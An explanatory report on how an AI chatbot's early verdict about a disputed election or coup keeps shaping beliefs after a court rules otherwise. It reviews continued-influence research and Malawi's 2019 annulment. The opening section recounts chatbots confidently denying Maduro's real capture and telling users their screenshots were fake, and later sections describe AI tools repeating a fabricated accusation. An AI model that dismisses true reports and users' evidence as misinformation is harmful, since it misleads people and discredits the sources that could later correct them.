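# The lasting influence of an AI's early verdict on a coup or disputed election after it is corrected

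## What is the problem with an early AI verdict that is later overturned?

When the losing side disputes an election or soldiers remove a president, people want to know what to call it long before any court has ruled. Many now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT. An *early verdict* is a chatbot's judgment of an election or seizure of power before the responsible court has ruled. If the court later rules the other way, the chatbot will probably give new users a different answer, but that does little for the people who read the first one. People often keep reasoning from a claim after learning that it is wrong. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, and they attribute it partly to the gap left in people's understanding when a denial doesn't explain what happened instead.

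### The Maduro answers of January 2026

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. Within hours, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots a question that assumed the invasion and capture had happened. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and described Maduro as still president as of late 2025. Anthropic's Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

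ChatGPT not only wrongly denied the event but also blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media misinformation, and Perplexity did much the same. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, describes users who showed chatbots screenshots of the news and were told the screenshots were fake. CJR warns that answers like these may lead people to believe they have been manipulated. This matters for later correction, because the correction would have to come from the same sources that such an answer discredits.

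Some of the systems did not search the web before answering. A language model, the software behind a chatbot, learns from text collected up to a certain date, which WIRED gave as September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. For anything later, the system has to search the web. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so an automatic router decides for each question whether to search. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put WIRED's question to ChatGPT again on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. Two days is too short for retraining, so they concluded that the router had failed the first time. Perplexity's spokesman gave a different reason for his company's error, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

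Accounts differ on how long the trouble lasted. A couple of hours after WIRED's test, Marcus found that ChatGPT had apparently been fixed. Levante-EMV reported that the denials continued through most of the day and ended about 24 hours after they began. Republic World (2026) put one set of questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and reported on 5 January that most of them answered accurately.

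This was an easy case. The question was whether something had happened, news organizations had already answered it, and nobody needed a judge.

### From the event to the ruling

Suppose an electoral commission declares a president re-elected and the opposition says that officials altered the tallies. That evening a million people ask a chatbot whether the election was stolen. It finds a few news reports and a cautious statement from observers, and tells most of them no. The petitions, hearings and perhaps a recount that follow can take months. Meanwhile, people repeat the answer to friends, and some use it to decide whether to join a protest. A court then orders an *annulment*, declaring the announced result void. From that day the chatbot reports the annulment to anyone who asks, but most of the people who asked on the first evening have no particular reason to ask again.

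A *correction* is any message that tells people an earlier claim was wrong, whether or not it includes an account of what did happen. A *retraction* is a correction that states only that the earlier claim is false or no longer stands. The chatbot's new answer is not a correction for someone who never sees it. A user who returns may get the new account with no mention of the old one, and may not notice that the two conflict. *Residual influence* is whatever part of the first answer's effect on belief or attitude survives a correction.

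### When the court disagrees

A ruling against an early verdict does not by itself show that the verdict was a mistake, though sometimes it plainly was. ChatGPT's denial on 3 January, for example, was false when users read it, and a search would have found reports that contradicted it. A court ruling would only have confirmed what a careful reader could already have known.

Other verdicts are reasonable given the evidence available at the time, but are overturned when a court sees more. Judges can make officials open ballot boxes or hand over server logs that no chatbot could have read on election night. An answer that fraud was unlikely may even have been well judged, since one in five of the outcomes that a good forecaster rates at 80 percent should fail to happen. Telling users afterwards that the first answer was a blunder would mislead them, because what changed was the evidence. Any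 fault lay in answering "no" when the evidence supported only "probably not".

The correction may also come from a court whose own authority is in dispute. In August 2024 Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice upheld Maduro's re-election, and the United States and several Latin American governments rejected the ruling, citing the court's lack of independence. A chatbot that had doubted the official result in July and dropped its doubts in August only because the tribunal had ruled would very likely have made its answer worse. Experiments on the continued influence effect mostly avoid this difficulty because the experimenter decides which claim is false. Outside the laboratory, a citizen who still believes the early verdict after a captured court has ruled may be right, but her questionnaire answers will look the same as those of someone who cannot let go of an error.

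It is often hard to tell at the time which of these situations applies, because the side that loses in court has a strong motive to call the judges biased, and occasionally the judges are biased.

### What a ruling can change

Whether an event was a coup depends on the facts and on how the word is defined. Political scientists commonly define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military, or by other people inside the state, to remove the sitting head of government. Applying that definition requires knowing who acted, what they did, and what the law allowed. The capture of Maduro is beyond doubt, but it was not a coup by this definition because the forces that seized him came from outside the Venezuelan state. It would be a coup under a broader definition that covers any removal of a leader by force.

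A court can upset either part of the verdict, the facts or the standard applied to them. It may change the facts by finding that the president signed his resignation freely, contrary to early reports that soldiers stood over him. Or it may accept every reported fact but hold that the constitution allowed parliament to dismiss him, in which case the removal was legal and the word "coup" no longer fits. If the court instead throws the case out for lack of jurisdiction, the facts and the standard stay as they were, though a hurried headline could easily suggest that the court had found there was no coup.

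Most people take "stolen" to mean that somebody cheated on purpose and that the cheating changed the winner. A court can annul an election for less, for instance because officials broke the rules for transmitting results, without finding that anyone stole a vote. Such a ruling overturns the early verdict that the election was sound, but it does not establish that the election was stolen. A chatbot that switched from one claim to the other would be replacing one unsupported verdict with another.

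### How many people ask, and how often the answers are wrong

Chatbots are still a minor source of news for most people. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and 13%, or roughly 35 million people, get news from them. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Internationally, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), but only 1% of people called AI their main source.

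Estimates of how many people use AI for election information depend on the survey question. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from caucusai, reports that 15% of the 1,892 registered voters Change Research polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots.

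An early AI verdict goes mainly to chatbot users, who are more inclined than other people to believe it. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, a poll of 1,036 US adults, found that only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable, and 35% expected AI to make correcting false information harder.

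The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, ran the most fully documented test of accuracy. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six models in June 2026, in English and Spanish, and analysts checked the answers to ordinary voter questions against official sources. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, has been testing seven chatbots on real voters' questions, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* gives its October results. AFP reports a test of eight models by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, posed as voters sympathetic to conspiracy theories, and Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the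 2026 US Midterms*. States United's *AI and Elections* reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

| Test | What it covered | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Ordinary voter questions, ten US states | 12% outdated or inaccurate in English, 18% in Spanish |
| IFPG, in NPR | Voters' questions on candidates, races and rules | 5.1% with a clear factual error; 13.9% of answers on how to vote outdated or inaccurate |
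| Forum AI, in AFP | Election-related queries | Almost 40% with at least one factual error |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | Election conspiracy theories | One in three with a factual error |
| States United | Common voter questions | 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) in autumn 2025; none in early 2026 |

The spread from zero to 40% reflects differences between the tests as much as differences between the chatbots. One team counts any error in a long answer, while another checks a short list of claims and counts missing information separately. Forum AI's figure deserves the least weight because, as Infobae points out, AFP did not say how many questions the company asked or how it scored the replies. Anthropic also objected to IFPG's method because part of the testing went through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared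 this with the ordinary web version and found similar results. For practical questions about voting, the 12% and 13.9% that two separate teams found are probably the best guide, although de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or a history of controversy.

All of these tests concern matters with a known answer, so none measures how often a chatbot misjudges a dispute that is still open. The models do well on old, familiar falsehoods. The chatbots in the Brennan Center's study disputed every conspiracy theory put to them, and no model in the June test affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. Norden agreed with Hendrix that fresh claims are the bigger worry, though he expects most of them to recycle old themes.

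That record is less reassuring for a disputed election than it looks, because the testers gave the models false claims, and a system that denied every allegation of fraud would have scored perfectly. If an election really had been rigged, such a system would give a confident but wrong early verdict. Something similar happened on 3 January, when two chatbots treated a startling but true report as misinformation.

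AI tools also make the opposite error. In late October 2026, when the monitoring group NewsGuard asked Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot about a fabricated accusation against a Senate candidate, they repeated it. When AFP asked after the claim had been widely debunked, the tools cited fact-checkers. Microsoft said little reliable information had existed at the time of the first query, which will also be the case on the first night of nearly every contested election.

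### Why it is unlike a newspaper's error

Newspapers also get elections wrong, and a news agency's mistake can appear in hundreds of them by morning. But everyone who reads a given article sees the same words. The newspaper can attach a correction to the article, rivals can quote the error, and anyone can look up the error years later.

A chatbot gives its verdict in many private conversations. Its answers tend to lean the same way because the same model produces them, and that lean can spread widely, since 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center. But de la Fuente and colleagues caution that a model can give materially different answers to the same question on different runs, so it is unclear who would need correcting, or about what.

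There is also no public record of what chatbots told their users. To study what chatbots said about the 2024 US campaign, MIT researchers had to collect 16 million answers themselves, and they found that some of the traits the models associated with candidates shifted over time, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. Those answers were replies to the researchers' own questions. The answers voters read are in company logs and the voters' own chat histories. This is why there is disagreement over when ChatGPT stopped denying Maduro's capture, and why nobody outside OpenAI can say how many people read the denial. When a company corrects an answer, as X did in 2024 after its chatbot Grok misstated ballot deadlines, it changes what later users read but not what earlier users took away.

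## Why does a corrected claim keep its influence, and how much remains?

A mistaken early verdict might continue to influence people's views even if everyone who read it also read the correction, understood it and could repeat it afterwards. Psychologists have studied this favorable case since the 1980s, mostly with a story about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

In 1988 Wilkes and Leatherbarrow gave volunteers a series of short messages about a fire investigation. An early message said that a closet held cans of paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Several messages later, the volunteers learned that the closet had been empty. They remembered the correction when asked directly, but when they explained the fire, they still mentioned the paint and gas more often than people who had never heard of either.

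Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, reused the story but varied when the correction came. Their 64 students at the University of Michigan read a booklet of 13 messages, one to a page, without turning back. One group read in the fifth message that the closet was empty, and nothing later contradicted it. A second group read in the fifth message that the closet held paint and gas, and in the sixth that this was wrong. A third group read the same claim but didn't get the correction until the twelfth message. Everyone then wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire.

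Ten of the questions were about facts in the messages. Another ten required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. These ten didn't mention paint or gas, so a reader who answered "the gas cylinders" had brought them up herself. A scorer who didn't know which group each reader was in counted these mentions, leaving out any that the reader contradicted.

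Both groups that had read the claim and its correction mentioned the paint and gas more than the group that had read neither. Surprisingly, an immediate correction worked no better than a late one, a result also reported in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994). Readers seem to have gone back to the discredited claim after the correction and drawn new conclusions from it. Psychologists had supposed that people fail to track down all the conclusions they drew while they believed a claim, but that would not fully explain the result, because readers corrected one message later would have had very few to track down. A company that withdrew a chatbot's verdict within minutes could therefore not count on speed alone to undo its influence.

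These experiments measure residual influence by comparing people who read the claim and its correction with people who never saw the claim. Many studies add a third group that reads only the claim, which shows how much the correction achieved. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction* reports that the corrected readers usually fall somewhere between the other two groups.

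How much influence seems to remain after a correction depends on the comparison group. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, ran the warehouse fire experiment online. In two of their experiments, the comparison group never read the original claim, but did read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They mentioned paint and gas as often as the people who had first believed the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that even a denial can plant the idea. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, object that the same results could equally mean that the correction had worked completely, because some people will guess that gas cylinders were involved in an explosion whatever they have read.

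### Why the claim survives

Most researchers start from the idea that people build a running account of an event in which one thing leads to another. For example, somebody stored gas carelessly, the gas caught fire, and the closet exploded. If people then learn there was no gas, their account no longer has a cause for the explosion. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) suggests that people may prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct one with a gap. When someone asks what caused the explosion, the only answer they have is one they know is false.

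There is decent evidence for the mental-account explanation. In another set of experiments, Johnson and Seifert found that readers kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause for what happened, but not when it was mentioned only incidentally. Supplying a different cause, such as arson, also tends to weaken the old one. *Debunking health myths on the internet* reports that Walter and Tukachinsky pooled the research in 2020 and found this explanation the most consistently supported.

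A verdict on an election usually explains other things people saw. The claim that the commission altered the tallies, for example, explains why the challenger was ahead at midnight and behind by morning. If a court then upholds the result because the petitioners did not prove their case, a voter who accepts the ruling no longer has an explanation for the odd jump in the numbers. An annulment can also leave a gap, because someone who had believed the announced result now knows that it doesn't stand but may not know who really got more votes.

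People can also fail to recall a correction when they need it. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of a reader who learns that John played hockey for New York, and then that he played for Boston. When the reader later sees the words "the team", both cities come to mind. On this view, people store the claim with a "not" attached and can forget the "not", especially in old age or when they are distracted. They remember the denial better if the claim has a ready opposite. People in one experiment rarely misremembered "not messy" as "messy", presumably because they had remembered it as "tidy", but they were more likely to misremember "not charismatic" as "charismatic". "Stolen" has an opposite, "fair", but a court that finds no proof of theft hasn't necessarily found that the election was fair.

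People can also remember the claim but forget where it came from. A reader of the fire story may recall that somebody blamed the paint and wrongly think this came from the final police report. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because many people who can recite the correction still use the claim.

Some people may keep relying on a corrected claim because they don't believe the correction. O'Rear and Radvansky asked their participants whether they believed the retraction, and most did not, according to Wittrock, Strobel and Tsakas (2023), in *Belief Updating with Misinformation*. If disbelief is the reason, part of what the literature counts as continued influence is not a reasoning error, since a reader who thinks a correction is wrong has good reason to keep relying on the original claim. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it*, tested whether disbelief explains the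 whole effect. People who believed the retraction relied less on the claim, but a substantial effect remained even when the retraction was highly credible.

People may also resist a correction because they dislike being told what to think. The evidence Lewandowsky and colleagues cite comes from mock trials in which a judge tells jurors to disregard some of the evidence. Jurors convicted more often when the judge explained the legal reasons at length than when he gave none. This finding applies only loosely to a long court judgment on a disputed election. Inadmissible evidence may well be true, so jurors who want to reach the right verdict have some reason to use it, whereas people have no such reason to rely on a tally sheet that a court has found to be forged.

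The last proposed cause is discomfort. Susmann and Wegener (2021), in *The role of discomfort in the continued influence effect of misinformation*, argue that a retraction leaves people holding two contradictory ideas, and that they can relieve the discomfort this causes by disregarding the retraction. People who felt more of this discomfort continued to rely more on the claim. This cause is hard to separate from the gap in the story, since not understanding what happened is itself uncomfortable. The two explanations may describe the reasoning and the feeling involved in a single process.

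Researchers keep finding that false claims influence people after being corrected, but they have mostly failed to reproduce a backfire effect, in which the correction strengthens belief in the claim. Before these later studies, Lewandowsky and colleagues warned in 2012 that a correction might backfire because repeating a false claim to deny it makes the claim more familiar and so more believable.

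### Retractions in a game with colored balls

All these explanations depend on a story, a memory of it, or someone to distrust. In *Retractions*, the economists Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) removed all three by having people guess the color of a ball, and still found the effect.

The computer picks a "truth ball", yellow or blue with equal chance, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each color. It then draws a ball, shows the color, and puts the ball back. The player isn't told whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball, and has to say how likely it is that the truth ball is yellow. A yellow draw is weak evidence for yellow, because it has a 60% chance of occurring if the truth ball is yellow (20% from the truth ball plus 40% from the two yellow noise balls) and a 40% chance if the truth ball is blue. A player who starts at 50% should therefore move to 60% after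 seeing one yellow draw.

After two draws, the player either sees a third draw or learns something about an earlier one. Suppose the first ball was yellow and the second blue, so her estimate is back at 50%. She should now say 60% if she learns that the blue ball was noise, because only the yellow draw counts, and also if she sees a new yellow ball, because it cancels the blue one. The retraction and the new ball give her the same information. Players earned more for accurate answers, and the earlier draws stayed on the screen.

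A new draw moved players' stated belief by 7.4 percentage points on average, and a retraction moved it by about half as much. After a retraction, their belief still differed by 3.2 points from that of players who had never seen the withdrawn ball. Gonçalves and colleagues ran the basic game on one recruitment platform in 2020 and on another in 2024 and got nearly the same result. Across all versions, 1,212 people took part. The effect persisted when players gave their beliefs only at the end of a round, which counts against the idea that people cling to a claim because they have already committed to it.

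The economists' explanation is that a retraction is harder to think through than new evidence. A player who sees a new yellow ball can simply move her answer toward yellow. When she is told that a ball was noise, she has to recall its color, work out what she concluded from it, and reverse that step. Consistent with this, players took longer over retractions and made larger errors. They did better when the withdrawn ball was the latest one, since they could return to their previous answer. That is slightly at odds with the warehouse fire, where an immediate correction didn't help, though a story about an explosion is probably harder to put out of mind than a ball.

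Wittrock and colleagues ran a similar game but found that the effect of a retraction depended on how players had first reacted to the draw. Players who had overreacted kept some of its influence after the retraction. Those who had underreacted overcorrected and finished below where they started. Only players who had given the draw its proper weight returned to the right place. The two teams disagree about the mechanism, but in both games many people misjudged a retraction that they had no motive to resist. If the second team is right, how strongly the first message moves people also matters, so the wording of an early verdict deserves care as well as its correction.

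### What a perfect reasoner would do

The same arithmetic can be applied to an election, and it shows what "fully corrected" ought to mean. Take a voter who thinks it equally likely that officials altered the tallies and that they didn't. A chatbot then tells her about leaked tally sheets, and she judges that such a leak is twice as likely if officials cheated as if they did not. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her odds by two:

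1:1 × 2 = 2:1, or 67%.

Later she learns that the sheets came from another country's election. They would have turned up whether or not anyone cheated, so they are not evidence either way. She should divide her odds by two, which returns them to 1:1, or 50%. If she behaves like the average player in the ball game, she undoes only about half of the shift and stops at about 59%, leaving nine points of residual influence. The half is measured on the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which evidence adds up.

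If this voter fully accepts the correction, she is left undecided, with a 50% belief in fraud. The news about the sheets removed a reason for suspicion but gave her no evidence that the election was clean. An observer who expected her belief in fraud to drop to zero would wrongly think she was being stubborn.

Suppose the court also orders a recount of the paper ballots, which matches the announced totals, and that such a match is four times as likely if nobody altered the tallies. Starting again from even odds, the voter should now put the odds that they were altered at 1:4, a probability of 20%. If she takes the recount fully into account but never discards the leaked sheets, her odds are instead 2:4, or 33%. She is much less suspicious than she was before the leak, so a pollster who compared her answers before and after would count her as corrected. But her belief is still 13 points too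 high because of the worthless sheets, which the pollster could detect only by comparing her with similar voters who never heard of them.

Residual influence is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the voter thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the court is lying and the sheets were real evidence. If she thinks the court's honesty has nothing to do with whether officials cheated, she should settle at about 54%, the weighted average of 50% and 67%. Gonçalves and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an investigator reviews a body of evidence and announces only the items that turn out to be worthless. Each announcement then makes the remaining items slightly more credible. If a court examines ten allegations and throws out one, a reasonable person may become more confident in the other nine. The ball game avoids this effect because the computer chooses at random which draw to check, which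 real courts and fact-checkers do not do.

### How large is the effect?

In 2012, Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that a retraction at most halves the number of times people refer to a false claim, and that in some studies it made no difference. Later work suggests that corrected claims do keep some influence, but often less than earlier studies found.

Laurent and colleagues repeated the warehouse experiment as closely as they could, in French and online, with 44 people. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. Across the six questions, the paint-and-gas answers could receive up to 60 points, and an even split would give them 15. People who had never read the claim gave them 15.8 points on average, barely more than an even split. People who had read the claim and then the correction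 gave them 21.7.

Psychologists measure such a gap in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals typically differ. The gap here was 0.69, compared with 1.52 in the original 1994 study. A gap of 1.52 means the average corrected reader relies on the false claim more than roughly 94% of people who never saw it. At 0.69, that share falls to about 75%. The newer study had only 44 participants, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 1.52.

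Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, are a better guide to the average. The two most often cited, by Chan and three co-authors in 2017 and by Walter and Tukachinsky in 2020, both find that corrections work but don't fully remove a claim's influence. Chan's team found that a large influence remains. Walter and Tukachinsky found one that is generally small and varies with the circumstances, according to a summary by Laurent and colleagues. By the usual convention, a "small" effect is about 0.2 on the scale above, which would leave the average corrected reader leaning toward the claim more than about 58% of people who never saw it. That difference hardly matters for one reader, but it could matter across a million readers of the same answer in a country where a few percentage points decide elections.

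An average can also hide cases where a corrected claim keeps no influence. *Did he or didn't he* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a retracted accusation still affects how people judge the person accused. In each of three experiments, about 300 Americans read 27 statements about a man named John. Most were dull, but one was damaging: he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbors' beloved tree. Some participants then read a plain retraction. Everyone rated how likable John was and answered questions in which they could use the accusation.

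| Accusation | Drop in likability (7-point scale), no retraction | Drop left after retraction | Rise in use of the accusation (7-point score), no retraction | Rise left after retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.74 | 0.15 | 3.69 | 0.23 |
| Kicked dog | 1.51 | 0.31 | 4.22 | 0.49 |
| Felled tree | 0.69 | None | 3.74 | 0.02 |

The influence left after the retraction was clearly more than chance only in the dog experiment, where the retraction removed about four-fifths of the damage to John's likability and nearly nine-tenths of the effect on people's reasoning. The affair experiment officially failed to find continued influence, but about a fifth of the damage to likability remained, as in the dog experiment, and a follow-up test in *Did he or didn't he* could not establish that this remainder was negligible. The tree experiment is the convincing null result, at least for reasoning,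 where almost no effect remained.

Either way, these retractions removed far more than half of the claims' influence, which the old rule treated as the limit. One likely reason is that the accusations explained very little. Mickelberg's team included a statement that fitted each one, such as that John and his wife saw a marriage therapist, but a reader can stop believing in the affair and still make sense of the therapy. Claims about events, unlike claims about strangers, tend to connect the other facts in a story.

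A disputed election involves claims that explain an event, such as "officials altered the count," and claims that describe a person, such as "the president is a cheat," who in this case is someone the public already knows.

### When the fact is corrected and the attitude is not

The political scientist Emily Thorson gave people a news story claiming that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon, and then corrected it. Readers accepted the correction but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never read the accusation, even when the correction came right after the claim. Thorson calls this a *belief echo*, an attitude that persists after the factual belief that produced it is gone.

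Mickelberg and colleagues note that the accusation's effect outlasted the correction only when the candidate belonged to the party the reader opposed. They suggest that the accusation fitted what readers already thought of the other side, which would make it harder to dislodge. This could also explain why the effect on John was small, since readers had no prior opinion of him. It also fits one of their earlier experiments, in which a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression kept affecting how people judged a patient.

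Belief echoes, the effects a false claim still has on people's attitudes after they accept that it is false, make it harder to measure whether a court ruling has undone the claim's influence. A voter may sincerely tell a pollster that the president did not steal the election, and still trust him less than she would have if no chatbot had told her that he did. A poll question about the facts would not measure that loss of trust.

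False accusations may also keep more influence after correction than false reassurances do. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections undid the effect of false good news but only part of the effect of false bad news. They reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the bad news had moved attitudes further to begin with. If elections work the same way, a mistaken "it was stolen" would keep more influence after correction than a mistaken "it was fair". That is a guess from one study about a different subject, and for supporters of the losing side "it was fair" may be the bad news.

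### Corrections wear off

The effect of a correction may fade with time. Corrected beliefs can drift back towards their earlier level, which psychologists call *belief regression*. To measure it, they ask people to rate how much they believe some doubtful statements, tell them which are true and which are false, and collect new ratings, some immediately and some after a delay. Belief in the false statements falls sharply at first and then gradually rises again.

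Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues retested people a month later and link the return of false beliefs to forgetting. The people who believed a statement again were mostly those who no longer remembered that it was false. This is the same retrieval problem as in the warehouse fire example, but over weeks. The claim is vivid and has had time to connect with other things a person knows, while the correction has to be remembered separately.

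Belief regression means that a figure from the end of an eight-minute session, such as the one with John, may overstate a correction's lasting effect. If a ruling lowers a voter's belief in fraud from 67% to 52% on the day, her answer then is weak evidence of what she will believe at the next election. Belief regression also suggests that reminding people of a correction is worthwhile, but in experiments that Lewandowsky and colleagues describe, three retractions worked no better than one against a claim that people had met once. Repeating the retraction helped only when people had met the claim several times, and even then it did not eliminate the claim's influence.

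### From a warehouse to an election

The warehouse fire in the experiments was fictional, and participants had no reason to care what caused it. Most read the claim once and got the correction minutes later from a source with no apparent stake in the matter. By the time a court rules, a voter may have been repeating a chatbot's early verdict for months and have forgotten where it came from.

A longer delay can increase or reduce the early verdict's influence, because people forget the verdict as well as the correction, especially if they asked out of idle curiosity. Laboratory studies cannot show which fades faster in a real dispute, because their participants did not have months to forget the claim or months of news coverage to remind them of it.

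Cases from outside the laboratory give a rough idea of how strongly false beliefs persist in the years after a correction. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe how the maker of Listerine mouthwash falsely advertised it for more than 50 years as a remedy for colds and sore throats. The US government made the company correct the claim, which it did in a 16-month, $10 million advertising campaign between 1978 and 1980. Belief in the claim fell, but 42% of Listerine users still thought the company was promoting the product as an effective cold remedy. Years after the invasion of Iraq, 20% to 30% of Americans believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found there. Neither figure cleanly measures the claim's remaining influence, because some of these people had probably never noticed the correction, and too few people had missed the original claim to form a comparison group.

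The most obvious limitation of the mouthwash and warehouse fire experiments is that participants had no stake in the answer, though it isn't certain how much difference a stake makes. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Do people keep believing because they want to*, had people with more and less racial prejudice read about a robbery, with details about race that the story later withdrew. Prejudice affected how much readers used those details, but not how well the retraction worked. Thorson's experiment with a political candidate points the other way, since whether any effect remained depended on the reader's party. Supporters of a defeated candidate have more at stake than the readers in either study, and unlike readers of the warehouse story, they can blame the judges.

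## Do people change their minds about an election or a coup when a court rules?

A court ruling on a disputed election can change what people think happened, who they think should hold office, and how much they trust elections in general. One of these can change without the others. A voter may still believe that the president won but accept that he must leave, because she thinks presidents should obey courts. Another voter may accept all of the court's findings but trust elections less, because he learned how carelessly officials handled the last one.

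The basic facts were never in doubt in South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television in December 2024. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. It settled some disputed details, such as whether he had ordered soldiers to drag lawmakers out of parliament, but its main task was to decide whether he had broken the constitution badly enough to lose his office. Someone who called the declaration an attempted coup that night might have been wrong about the law, but was unlikely to have been wrong about what happened.

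### What an annulment leaves open

Malawi held a presidential election in May 2019, and the electoral commission declared President Peter Mutharika re-elected with 38.57% of the vote. *Malawians see declining quality of elections* (Chunga, 2020) reports that Lazarus Chakwera, who came second with 35.41%, and Saulos Chilima, who came third, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result because they believed it was rigged. The court annulled it in February 2020. Mmegi's *Reflections on Malawi's 2019 elections court decisions* describes a 500-page judgment that cited widespread irregularities, including the use of correction fluid on election papers, and ordered a new vote within 150 days. The Supreme Court upheld the annulment in May. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *Malawi against background of global declines democracy scores a win*, this was only the second time, after Kenya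 in 2017, that an African country's highest court had annulled a presidential election.

The Constitutional Court also held that a president needs more than half the votes, which nobody had won even on the announced figures. It did not find that Chakwera had beaten Mutharika. Chakwera won the new election comfortably, but Chilima was his running mate by then, so that vote doesn't show who really came first in 2019 either.

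An annulment for faulty procedure therefore contradicts some early verdicts and leaves others standing:

| Early verdict | Does the annulment contradict it? |
|---|---|
| "The commission ran the election properly." | Yes |
| "The president lawfully won re-election." | Yes |
| "The president got the most votes." | No, but the official count is no longer good evidence for it |
| "The challenger really won." | No, but the annulment doesn't confirm it |
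| "Somebody stole the election." | No, but confirming it would take a finding of deliberate cheating that changed the winner |

Short accounts of a ruling can easily leave out these distinctions. *‘Malawians don’t trust MEC’*, in the Malawian newspaper The Nation, reports that the court based its ruling on serious irregularities in how the commission managed the results. The Human Rights Foundation calls the elections "fraudulent", and D+C's *Newfound faith in legal system* reports that the court found the results had been manipulated. A chatbot that relied on either of the last two would probably tell users that the court had found fraud.

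### Malawi before and after the ruling

Afrobarometer, a research network that runs surveys across Africa, interviewed 1,200 Malawian adults in November and December 2019, while the court was still hearing the case. Chunga reports that 57% thought the announced results did not match the actual count, and 36% thought they did. The annulment therefore confirmed what most Malawians already believed. It could correct the views only of the minority who had accepted the result, and they were probably mostly supporters of Mutharika's party. Among that party's supporters, 62% trusted the electoral commission, compared with 13% of supporters of Chakwera's party and 11% of supporters of Chilima's.

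The judges were in a good position to persuade them. *Most Malawians see legal challenge to election results as justified* (Kayuni, 2020) reports that 68% of people in the same survey trusted the courts, twice the share that trusted the commission. Supporters of Mutharika's party were more likely than Chakwera's to call the courts neutral (79% to 62%), and two-thirds of Mutharika's party's supporters also agreed that a president must obey the courts even when he thinks they are wrong. Someone who holds that view can accept a new election without agreeing that the old one was flawed.

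But Mutharika's supporters gave these answers before the court ruled against him. It is easier to call a court neutral before it rules against your candidate, and Kayuni himself noted that the annulment could change some minds. The survey measured trust in the judges before the ruling, so it can't show whether his supporters believed the judges afterwards or decided that the courts were biased.

Later surveys help a little. Afrobarometer returned in February 2022, according to Afrobarometer's *Malawi Round 9 summary of results* (2022), and again in 2024.

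| Share of Malawians who | Late 2019 | February 2022 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the courts | 68% | 62% | 63% |
| Trust the electoral commission | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| Prefer elections as the way to choose leaders | 55% | 65% | n/a |

The 2022 trust figures come from raw counts in IHSN's *Afrobarometer Survey 2022* (2025), a catalog entry for the survey data. The figure for elections comes from Akinocho's *As Africans enter busy political year, scepticism marks weakening support for elections* (2024). The latest figure for the courts comes from Afrobarometer's *Majority of Malawians trust the courts, but prefer traditional leaders* (2024), and the latest figure for the commission comes from The Nation's *MEC rebukes Afrobarometer*.

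D+C reported that the annulment had boosted trust in the judiciary, but any boost was gone two years later. The apparent fall from 68% to 62% is weak evidence of a real decline, because nobody has weighted the raw counts to match the population and each survey has a margin of error of about three points.

Trust in the commission rose, but the ruling may not be the reason. People tend to trust elections more when their side wins, and by 2022 the opposition supporters of 2019 were on the winning side. That could explain the whole increase, and perhaps the recovery in support for elections too. The commission told The Nation that the latest survey understates its standing because most of the interviews took place before the September 2025 election, which it believes it ran well.

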